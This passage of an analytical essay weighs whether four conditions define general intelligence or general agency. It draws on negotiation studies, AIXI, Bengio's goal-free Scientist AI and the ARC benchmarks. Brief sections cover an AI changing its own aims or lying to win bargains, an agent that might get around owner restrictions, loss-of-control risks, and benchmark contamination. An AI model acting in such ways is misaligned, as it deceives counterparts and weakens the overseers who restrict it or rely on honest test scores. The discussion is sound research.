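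Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested agents in negotiations where the buyer knew how strong demand for a product was and the seller had to infer it from the buyer's offers. In 9,840 negotiations, nine models reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time, but they took about three rounds on average, while ideally rational players would have taken 1.25. The strongest models never accepted a deal that lost them money, but the weakest did so in 19.2 per cent of negotiations.

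The division of the gain depended on the model's developer. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. These look like habits the models already had before the negotiation. A model with a firm habit may still respond to the other side, but a good result against one opponent could just mean that the habit happened to suit that opponent.

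Some negotiation strategies succeed without modelling the opponent. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier strategy, MiCRO, which used no opponent modelling or learning. It outperformed the strongest entrants from four years of an international competition by exploiting regularities in the competition's scenarios.

In their own tournament, agents bargained over freight prices, and a matching procedure then decided which of the agreed deals went ahead. Nine language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two best purpose-built programs and won none. These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about those systems. The failure of one purpose-built program is more informative. It had learned to bargain one-to-one, and as a carrier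 it won a match 62 per cent of the time in a balanced market but only 16 per cent when customers were scarce. Its training had not included rivals who might take a customer after the two sides had agreed on a price.

### Markets run by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained over real goods on their behalf for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought the employee it represented a snowboard identical to one he already had.

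In parallel runs, the company gave some people a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got \$2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid \$2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was \$12. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Some of Opus's advantage may have come from reading the other side better, but it could also have come from asking for more at the start. For example, Opus opened at \$60 for a ruby that Haiku listed at \$40.

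Agents have shown weaknesses in other markets. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, had agents order meals for simulated customers from up to 300 restaurants. The agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times more valuable than a good one. An agent that takes the first offer is not considering what the other side might accept. When the search returned a hundred results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found that shopping agents sometimes overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals.

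Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, placed language-model agents in a double auction, where buyers and sellers call out prices that anyone can accept. When humans trade in such markets, prices soon settle near the level where supply meets demand. When the language models traded, prices settled more slowly or not at all. When an agent decided to trade instead of continuing to adjust its price, its written reasoning tended to shift from strategy to urgency.

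The agents may have failed for some reason other than an inability to model other traders. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran a double auction in which the traders were programs that named prices at random, subject only to a ban on trading at a loss. The market still captured nearly all the possible gains. A market's rules can therefore account for most of its efficiency, even when its traders do not understand each other.

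### A partner whose interests change

A test of deliberate interaction therefore needs a partner with whom no fixed habit will work. Suppose the grocery agent has to negotiate with a simulated cheesemaker. A program stores her interests as numbers and decides what she will accept, while a language model only words her emails. Long or eloquent messages then can't win her over unless they contain an offer she wants.

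In half the runs she is short of cash and wants quick payment, and in the other half she is short of time and wants fewer deliveries. The concession she wants is worth £3 a week to her and costs the shop £1, while the other is worth nothing to her. She never says which she wants, but her emails contain hints. An agent that understands the hints can offer the right concession in return for a lower price, while one that guesses will be right about half the time.

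The testers would then show each agent's offer to a cheesemaker of the other kind. Suppose the intended partner accepts 32 of 40 offers and the other accepts 14. The 18 extra acceptances are due to how well the offers fit the intended partner. If both accepted equally often, the agent would have made generally attractive offers without showing that it understood the intended partner.

After two months, the interest of the woman who was short of cash changes. She mentions in passing that she has paid off her loan and that her van is now always in the garage. In a comparison group, she mentions instead that she has bought a goat. The agent should propose fewer deliveries when it hears about the loan and the van, and leave the deal alone when it hears about the goat. As with the late bread, the agent's first move after the news matters most.

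A separate stage would check whether the agent distinguishes its negotiating partner's beliefs from the facts. The agent knows that the winter market is open, where she could make £4, but her emails show that she thinks it has closed and that she could make only £2. The testers privately ask the agent for the lowest share she would accept. The answer should be just over £2, and an agent that says £4 has used its own knowledge instead of hers. In a reworded version, she walked past the open market that morning, so she knows it is open and the answer should rise. In the first version, whether the agent tells her about the market or takes advantage of her mistake depends on its values.

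Finally, the agent promises to buy ten cheeses a week until June in return for a discount. In April the testers clear the conversation but keep the notes, and another supplier offers a similar cheese for less. If the agent switches without telling the cheesemaker, its promise was only a prediction that it would keep buying. It keeps its commitment if it continues to buy, or if it asks the cheesemaker to release it and accepts a refusal.

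## Whether the four conditions are necessary, independent and sufficient

An agent that passed all the tests described so far would make a good shopkeeper. Whether a system could be generally intelligent without passing them is a separate question. The reasons for the four conditions fit together into one argument:

1. A generally intelligent system can cope with an open-ended range of situations.
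2. Some of those situations will change in ways its designers did not foresee, so the system must revise its knowledge and itself.
3. In some, nobody will be there to score the results, so the system must judge them.
4. Some will contain other agents whose choices affect the results, so the system must deal with those agents deliberately.
5. A generally intelligent system must therefore meet all four conditions.

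### Gaps in the argument

"Cope" can mean only working out what to do, or it can also mean doing it. A surgeon who advises an Antarctic station by radio can diagnose a patient and decide on treatment, but someone else has to operate. If coping only requires what the surgeon does, it doesn't follow that a generally intelligent system must act. If coping also requires acting, the argument assumes that general intelligence includes agency, which is the point in dispute.

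The second premise combines two demands, revisable knowledge and self-revision. When a flood closes a road, a satellite navigation system needs updated road data, but it can find a new route by its usual method. Unforeseen change therefore supports the demand for revisable knowledge more directly than the demand for self-revision, which matters only when the method itself is at fault, as with the grocery agent's rule about milk. Even then, the developer could send an update. The system must revise itself only if problems arise faster than outsiders can fix them, which is more likely on a probe near Jupiter than in a shop whose owner is easy to reach.

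The other premises also allow exceptions. A system without a scorer could set out the options and leave the choice to someone else. A supermarket sells to thousands of strangers a day at fixed prices without working out what any of them believes. And a system can fail in some situations and still be general, just as a person can without a sense of smell. A condition is therefore necessary only if the situations that call for it are so common and varied that a system that failed in them would have little generality.

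### An ideal agent that never changes its method

AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, is a counterexample to the need for self-revision. At each step $t$ it chooses its action by the rule

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_t + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = o_{1:m} r_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, and $m$ is the last step. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be producing everything AIXI observes, $U$ is the computer that runs it, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Shorter programs get more weight, so a 10-bit program has eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. AIXI discards a program as soon as an observation contradicts it. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose well later.

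AIXI corrects its beliefs as well as any agent could, but the rule in its formula never changes. In Koch's terms, it stays in the fixed regime. If AIXI is generally intelligent, then self-revision is not necessary for general intelligence as such.

The best reply is that AIXI doesn't need to revise its method because it already considers every computable explanation at every step. A system with limited resources has to ignore most explanations, and if it ignores the wrong ones, it needs some way to change what it considers. Self-revision would then be necessary only for limited systems, but these include every system anyone could build.

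The reply doesn't establish that a finite system needs structural self-revision. Koch discusses a type of neural network that an outside program trains until the network's own activity contains a second learning method. The network can then use that method to adapt to a new task, and Koch counts the change as local as long as the method stays the same. A finite system with a good fixed learning method might cope for a very long time.

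AIXI also lacks value appraisal, because its rewards come from outside, like the evening scores from the grocery owner's software.

### Amnesia and isolation

In 1953, surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Two years later his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. He could hold a conversation, but he forgot new people within minutes and did the same jigsaws day after day without getting faster. He had lost most of his ability to change in lasting ways, but it would be strange to say he had lost his general intelligence.

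Molaison had not lost all capacity for self-revision. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having tried before. This was blind, local self-revision, so he is not a clear counterexample.

A stricter case is an imaginary woman who wakes every morning exactly as she was at thirty. In a day she can learn a card game, repair a radio and comfort a friend, but she can never become a baker, because that takes longer than a day. Her intelligence is general across tasks that fit into a day, but she fails at nearly all longer tasks that depend on learning. Self-revision therefore seems necessary for building up competence over time, but not for breadth at any one moment. To settle whether she qualifies, a definition of general intelligence has to state how long the tasks it covers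 may last.

An engineer who, after an injury, can no longer tell what anyone else believes or wants might still design bridges, learn Portuguese from books and plan her garden. Most people would say that she is generally intelligent but has a serious gap. Deliberate interaction then seems to be competence in one large area of life, and competence in other areas doesn't seem to depend on it. A person alone on an island is a weaker counterexample to the claim that deliberate interaction is necessary, because she could still bargain if a ship arrived.

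### Answering questions without goals

A system might also be generally intelligent without pursuing anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ingredients of agency: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A system can have some of these without the others. Someone completely paralysed by locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A program that sorts photographs according to the evidence has no goals in this sense, but it acquires a preference if its designer arbitrarily gives one category double weight.

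The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no goals and very few ways to act. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use them to calculate how likely an answer is to be true. If the grocer asked whether a price rise would drive customers away, it might answer that the probability is 0.7, regardless of what anyone wanted. It could predict how a cheesemaker would bargain but would not bargain with her. It would meet none of the four conditions in full, because it would have no aims to act on and people would control its retraining.

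*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training might avoid creating goals by accident. The proposed system would record most text as a claim that somebody made. For example, it would store "the engineer said on Monday that the bridge is safe" and treat whether the bridge is safe as an open question. It would therefore learn to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training would also never reward a prediction based on what happens after people act on it.

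They prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training would push it towards that pattern. But the paper specifies only what the conversion of text into claims must achieve and gives no finished method for doing it, so the Scientist AI is still a theoretical counterexample. LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, makes the broader claim that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds.

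Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, rejected this separation in 2023, arguing that every step of general reasoning is a step towards some outcome, so general intelligence cannot exist without goal-directedness. But the outcome could be an answer to someone else's question, which would not give the system a lasting aim. The separation faces a greater difficulty because Bengio and colleagues assign any agency needed for creative thought to another program that calls on the predictor. If original research needs that program, the predictor alone may not be general enough, and the two together have agency.

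Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, replaces the single agent with a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document. A translation system might have extensive knowledge of the world but would have no plans to change it. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover any task people wanted done.

The collection might well revise itself, because it adds to its own methods. But the customers would supply the aims and decide which results were good enough. If the customers count as part of the system, it may meet all four conditions because they do. Without them, the collection is broadly competent but has no overall aims, which counts against the claim that general intelligence needs value appraisal.

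### General intelligence or general agency

A defender of the conditions could reply that Drexler's services and the Scientist AI have general intelligence and lack only general agency. That description is fair, but the original claim was that a system must meet the conditions to be generally intelligent. If the conditions define only general agency, these systems are no longer counterexamples, but a system that fails the conditions could still be AGI.

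Whether someone needs general agency depends on the task. A grocer who wants to leave her shop for a year needs it, because a Scientist AI could answer every question about the shop but wouldn't restock the milk. A medical researcher who wants to know which of forty compounds to test may need only the answer.

It may also be easy to turn an intelligent system without agency into an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could do this to their Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back what happened. If such a simple loop were enough, most of the difficulty would be in building the intelligence, and the absence of agency would be weak evidence that a system fell far short of AGI. The loop would still need a goal and somewhere to keep what the system learned, and whether those are easy to add is an empirical question.

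It would be clearer to treat AGI and general agency as separate terms, and to claim only that the four conditions describe general agency. One could instead stipulate that AGI means general agency. Mark Gubrud's 1997 description gives this some support, since many operations that need a human mind involve running something.

### Meeting one condition without another

Even as an account of general agency, the list may contain redundant conditions. Evolution is the best example of self-revision without the other three. In an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, several populations of bacteria evolved much higher mutation rates. If the system includes both the bacteria and their surroundings, it changed one of its own mechanisms for changing, which Koch would class as structural. But evolution does not judge outcomes, pursue aims or negotiate.

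The other conditions are harder to separate. The table compares evolution with some simple programs. A condition counts as met even if the system meets it only in a narrow field.

| System | Self-revision | Value appraisal | Purposeful action from revisable knowledge | Deliberate interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Yes | No | No | No |
| Route planner with a fixed map | No | Yes | No | No |
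| Route planner that corrects its map | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bargaining program that infers what its partner wants | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first route planner is a fixed optimiser. It weighs time against fuel using a built-in formula, but still routes vans over a bridge that collapsed last year. The second planner learns that the bridge is gone. The bargaining program updates its estimate of what a supplier wants after each offer and uses that estimate to choose its next offer, but its rules for doing both never change.

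These programs meet more and more of the conditions in a fixed order. To choose an offer for its expected effect, a program must predict how the other side will respond, correct that prediction when it is wrong, and prefer some results to others. Deliberate interaction therefore requires purposeful action, which requires some form of value appraisal. In a narrow field, a program that met the conditions of self-revision and deliberate interaction would meet all four.

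The conditions are more independent when an agent must meet them across a wide range of situations. The bargaining program can assign a number to every possible deal and still be unable to judge whether it is wrong to sell all the baby milk to one trader. An agent that takes each new goal from its owner could act purposefully at almost anything, but would have no standard to apply when it had no orders. Broad value appraisal must therefore remain a separate condition. The independence of deliberate interaction is more doubtful. An agent that acts purposefully in every kind of situation will have to deal with people in some of them, so this condition may follow from the others.

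### Changing one's aims to get a better deal

One condition can also affect another without either implying the other. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that bargaining can give an agent a reason to change its own aims. This usually requires that other agents' behaviour matters to it and that they can at least partly see its aims. The agent must also expect the change to serve its present aims.

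That last requirement can be met when other agents respond to the agent's aims themselves. Otherwise it seems impossible to meet, because the agent could apparently adopt whatever behaviour served its present aims better and keep those aims. In their example, two agents must agree how to split \$100 or get nothing. If one has visibly changed itself so that it would hate to receive less than \$80, the other will probably accept \$20. Only saying that it would hate a smaller share would be less convincing.

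The trick fails when both have used it, because then no deal is possible. Suppose a fraction $q$ of possible partners are stubborn in this way, and two flexible agents split the money equally. A stubborn agent gets \$80 from each flexible partner and nothing from a stubborn one, while a flexible agent gets \$50 and \$20. Stubbornness pays if

$$80(1-q) > 50(1-q) + 20q,$$

which holds when $q$ is below 0.6. An agent that expects to meet mostly stubborn partners should stay flexible.

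Making oneself unable to lie can also be unwise. Miller and colleagues describe an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the fields if they can't tell which it is. An agent that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If an agent loses 10 points when its castle is destroyed and 2 when its fields are raided, the honest agent loses 5 on average and the agent known to lie loses 2.

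A series of such bargains can also leave an agent opposed to what it originally wanted. In another of their examples, an AI that wants only paperclips agrees to care equally about thumbtacks in order to gain an ally that wants only thumbtacks. Later, a powerful rival that hates paperclips threatens war unless both adopt its aims, and they agree because peace will produce so many thumbtacks. The first AI ends up hating paperclips, even though each change looked good by the aims it had at the time. It could have prevented this by accepting only changes that were also good by its original aims, though allies might then trust it less.

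The argument connects deliberate interaction, value appraisal and self-revision without making any of them redundant. An agent that can't change its aims can still bargain, and may gain the same advantage from a contract or a good reputation. The ability to change aims can even weaken a reputation, because an agent that has cheated can change itself again to win back trust.

### Companies and copper traders

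A large company seems to meet all four conditions. It rewrites its procedures, judges its results, corrects its forecasts and negotiates with suppliers. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can be an agent in its own right, because its attitudes need not match those of its members.

Three directors might agree to expand only if demand is growing and the company can afford it. Anna believes both. Ben believes only that demand is growing, and Carla believes only that the company can afford it. Two of the three accept each point, but only Anna would expand. If the board votes on the two points separately and follows the result, the company will expand against the judgement of most of its directors.

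A company can count as a general agent without weakening the definition much, but it is a poor example of artificial intelligence because people do much of its thinking. If a company replaced one bookkeeper with a program, it would still meet the four conditions, but we would learn nothing about the program from that. A claim of AGI must therefore define the system being tested so that it excludes the people.

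Narrow systems present a greater problem for sufficiency. A program that trades only copper could meet all four conditions if its makers gave it a standard for weighing profit against risk, a forecasting model that it corrects, the ability to rewrite its trading rules, and a negotiation module that infers what each mining company wants. It still could not do, or learn to do, an unrelated task such as baking bread.

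The obvious fix is to require the program to meet each condition across an open-ended range of situations. This excludes the copper trader, but only by adding a requirement for range, which would still have to be tested by seeing how the system does in a varied set of situations. Even a system that passed might not be very competent. A five-year-old learns new games, has firm views about fairness, corrects her mistakes and negotiates over bedtime. She is a general agent, but she couldn't run a shop. The four conditions set no level of competence, so they are not sufficient for any definition of AGI that requires one.

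### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation without having any intelligence. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. Each time a tester types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

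A similar machine could pass any time-limited test of the four conditions that is based only on conduct. Its table would contain the right response to the late bread, and a different response for the copies that were told only about the cakes. It would appear to correct its beliefs and change its rules, although its programmers had chosen every response in advance. Conduct alone therefore cannot prove that a system meets the conditions.

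But nobody could build the machine. If a tester could type any of a million sensible things at each of 30 turns, the table would need to cover $10^{180}$ sequences, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. A real system that handles many new situations must produce its answers in some more compact way. Its conduct is good evidence of such a method, but many are possible, and some may not meet the conditions.

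Luck is a less serious worry. In *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, Kyambadde (2023) imagines a pupil who passes a multiple-choice algebra exam by guessing. If the exam had 20 questions with five options each, the pupil's chance of scoring at least 80 per cent would be about one in 72 million.

In another version, Johnny reads the questions through a hidden device to a friend, who tells him the answers. Kyambadde concludes that intelligence requires self-sufficiency, meaning that the system itself must deserve the credit for solving a problem. Kyambadde therefore denies that AIXI or language models are generally intelligent, because designers wrote or tuned the methods these systems use.

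That goes too far, because training a model is more like teaching Johnny algebra a year before the exam than like whispering answers to him during it. The friend who whispers is doing the algebra for him, but Johnny would deserve credit for work he had learned to do. The requirement still excludes a system whose staff secretly step in when it gets stuck, and testers should check for that.

Testers can better tell Block's machine from an agent with beliefs by changing something inside the system. Altering one entry about the bread delivery in the machine's table would change only the conversations that reach that entry, whereas altering an agent's belief about the delivery should change its plans for breakfast boxes, staff hours and the hotel contract, all in ways that make sense together.

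### A threshold or a matter of degree

Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. The argument relies on an analogy with Turing completeness, a computing system's ability to carry out any computation given enough memory and time. A system that falls just short of Turing completeness cannot compensate by running faster. Ruthenis holds that a generally intelligent system must be able to build a model of anything it meets, however unfamiliar, and plan with that model. A system that could only combine ready-made models would be different in kind, even if it had so many that an observer could not tell the two apart.

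On this view, a system could cross the threshold before its behaviour changed much. The general part might at first have little computing power, or older habits might usually override it. Small experiments on such a system could mislead, because they would mostly reveal the habits.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. Turing completeness is easy to achieve, and ordinary computers have had it for decades, apart from their limited memory, without being generally intelligent. The hard part must therefore be planning well with new models, which seems to come in degrees. One planner can handle more variables than another, look further ahead, or need less help. People also vary greatly in how well they reason about unfamiliar things.

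Gradual change can still produce a sudden difference in results. Suppose that each improvement a system makes to itself leads to another one $r$ times as large. Starting from an improvement of size 1, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-r} \quad \text{for } 0 \le r < 1.$$

The total is 2 when $r$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When $r$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A developer who watched $r$ rise steadily might see modest gains for years and then enormous ones, without the system acquiring a new kind of ability. Real improvements would eventually run into limits on data or hardware, so the formula only illustrates the pattern.

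All four conditions seem to come in degrees. A system may change many of its rules or few, and its values may cover only familiar cases or strange ones too. Its beliefs may change quickly or slowly, and it may understand one kind of partner better than another. A definition therefore needs a minimum for each condition, because a system could fail one and still have a high average. A system that scored 0.9 on three conditions and 0 on the fourth would average 0.675, more than a system that scored 0.6 on all four, although only the second would meet every condition to some degree.

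### Traits that safety researchers want to limit

Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one of their three ingredients of agency would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI system. Of the three, they want to remove goals, which would also remove most of value appraisal and purposeful action. They also list persuasion among the abilities that would make an uncontrolled system dangerous. The systems that best fit a definition of AGI based on the four conditions would therefore be the kind they advise against building.

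Companies compete to be first to AGI. If the definition of AGI required self-revision and skill at influencing people, a company might add both to a product that worked well without them, even though a definition is not a recommendation.

Some safer designs would also score lower. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes installing a software patch. A predictor without goals would forecast the consequences, and the wider system would add independent checks and operational controls. If the patch were to the agent's own code, the agent would only propose the revision, and others would decide whether to make it. That is a weaker form of self-revision, but many owners would prefer it.

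Testers could partly avoid this conflict by measuring what an agent can do in a sealed simulation, while its owner restricts what it may do in the shop. This would not satisfy someone who thinks the ability itself is dangerous, since an owner can lift a restriction and a capable agent might get around it. Calling what the four conditions measure "general agency" would help more, because a company could then claim general intelligence for a system that only answers questions. Its engineers would not need to give it goals to make that claim, and a high score for general agency could be a reason to supervise a system more closely.

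## Definitions based on measured performance

Performance-based definitions provide several standards by which a company could claim general intelligence for a system that only answers questions. They range from a formula that nobody can calculate to a trial of a few days in an office job. None mentions all four conditions, but some would be hard to satisfy without meeting one or two.

### Universal intelligence

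Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared experts' definitions of intelligence and found a common theme, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They made the idea exact with a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, is a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$, is the weighted sum of these expected rewards. Each extra bit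 halves an environment's weight, so agents that prefer simple explanations score higher on average.

Suppose only three environments exist. In the first, the agent earns rewards by alternating between two buttons. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then earn a larger reward on the way down. The third is chess. The program lengths here are invented, and real ones would be much greater.

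| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Chess program's expected reward | Simple learner's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Slide | 4 | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The chess program's universal intelligence is $0.0125 + 0.00625 + 0.001 \approx 0.020$, and the learner's is $0.1125 + 0.0375 + 0.0001 \approx 0.150$. By this measure, the learner is more than seven times as intelligent, although it plays chess very badly. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

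The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 2 bits and the other environments 5 and 6. The chess program would then score about 0.255 and the learner about 0.063, which reverses the ranking. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they had no elegant way to make that choice. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that almost any computable agent can score near the top of the scale if the machine is chosen to suit it.

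Legg and Hutter also had to decide how an agent would learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it would require the agent to understand language. They settled on a reward signal from the environment, much as a dog gets treats for tricks. They point out that a perfect agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time. They concede that people make this judgement internally, as when a hot object hurts, but their formula deliberately leaves value appraisal out.

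The measure does capture purposeful action from revisable knowledge, because an agent that starts out ignorant of its environment usually has to learn how it works to earn much reward. Self-revision makes no difference, since AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, never changes its method. Other agents count only as parts of an environment. A cheesemaker whom a computer could simulate belongs to some environment in $E$, but simulating her would take such a long program that skill at bargaining with her would add almost nothing to the score.

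### Efficiency at acquiring skills

Legg and Hutter leave computing resources out of their definition. A rat with human abilities, they say, would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, is concerned with a different economy, that of knowledge and practice. Developers can buy a high score at any one task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. With some of the notation simplified, the formula is

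$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{G}{P + E} \right].$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the skill level that counts as good enough, and $\omega_T$ is the value of reaching it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. $G$ is how far the task goes beyond the training, $P$ is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and $E$ is how much relevant new information it received during training.

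$G$ is high when the simplest rule that fits the training needs a lot of rewriting to handle new cases. Suppose a teacher tells a learner that the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that every point above zero is true. If −0.1 turns out to be true as well, this rule fails, but a learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

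Suppose two systems always reach the required level on a task for which $\omega$ and $\theta$ are 1 and $G$ is 0.6. One starts with 0.1 of the solution and receives 0.3 in training, so it scores $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. The other starts with 0.5 and receives another 0.5 in training, so it scores $0.6/1 = 0.6$. By this measure, the first system is two and a half times as intelligent as the second, although both end up equally skilled.

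In Chollet's scheme, the intelligent system is the procedure that trains a neural network, and the finished network is only a "skill program", a static record of what the system can do at one task. Kenton and colleagues similarly counted a training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. Chollet's system has a limited kind of self-revision. It changes its own state after each piece of feedback, but its method for making those changes stays fixed, and it starts afresh on every task. An external scoring function rates its responses. Chollet states that the scheme does not model why the system should pursue its goal, so the scheme includes revisable knowledge but assumes the purpose.

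Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring every possible intelligence on one scale. He argues that a practical test should compare machines with people and assume only the knowledge people are born with. According to the theory he adopts, this knowledge is a basic grasp of objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and space.

### The ARC tests

Chollet designed the first ARC test, ARC-AGI-1, on this principle in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In the first competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent, helped by test-time training. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but needs longer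 reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent.

Keeping the official test puzzles private did not fully protect them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, explains that a model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve and check them, and train on the results until the private puzzles contain little that is new to it. The foundation believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to ARC's colours, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

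ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has at most seven types of action, and gets no explanation of what the actions do or how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For level $l$ of a game with $n$ levels, of which the player completes the first $k$, the formulas are

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2, \qquad \text{game score} = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

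The player takes $a_l$ actions, and a reference person took $h_l$. Later levels have more weight. The foundation says a level can earn at most 115 per cent, but the printed formula would allow 132. Either way, a game's total cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

Suppose the reference person needs 10, 10 and 20 actions for the first three of five levels. An AI system takes 10, 20 and 40, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so its game score is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.75)/15 = 15$ per cent, even though it finished three of the five levels. Squaring the ratio of human to AI actions heavily penalizes trial and error. The top two entries in an early competition had explored as widely as they could, hoping to find a winning sequence.

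The foundation reported that people could solve all the games, while the best AI model in March 2026 scored 0.5 per cent. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished, so a typical person might fail several games. The reference person is also the upper-median player among those who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who gave up.

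A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had built by hand. On another game it scored zero with or without the harness. The official results exclude such harnesses because a good score might reflect the ingenuity of the people who built them.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities the games test, and this is the closest the benchmark comes to value appraisal. But the standard instructions tell the model to win, and the designers have already decided what counts as winning. The player has to discover the designers' goal, as the grocery agent might work out from old emails what the owner wants. The foundation's earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), used the more accurate phrase "goal acquisition". The games do test purposeful action from revisable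 knowledge, since a player who keeps a wrong idea of the rules wastes moves. They barely test deliberate interaction. A game may contain an object that behaves as if it had aims, and a player might lure it away, but the player can't make it an offer because they share no language.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine definitions and replaced the single threshold with a series of levels, called Levels of AGI. Their first principle is to judge a system by its capabilities, not its processes. They think a brain-like process is unnecessary, partly because current language models have succeeded without learning as people do. They rate performance and autonomy on separate scales, so a system can be at a different level on each.

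| Level | Performance across most cognitive tasks | Autonomy in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | A person does everything |
| 1 | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Tool |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Consultant |
| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Collaborator |
| 4 | Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Expert who leads the work |
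| 5 | Superhuman: better than everyone | Independent agent |

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and similar systems at the first level, Emerging AGI. They consider Competent AGI the level closest to what most people had meant by "AGI".

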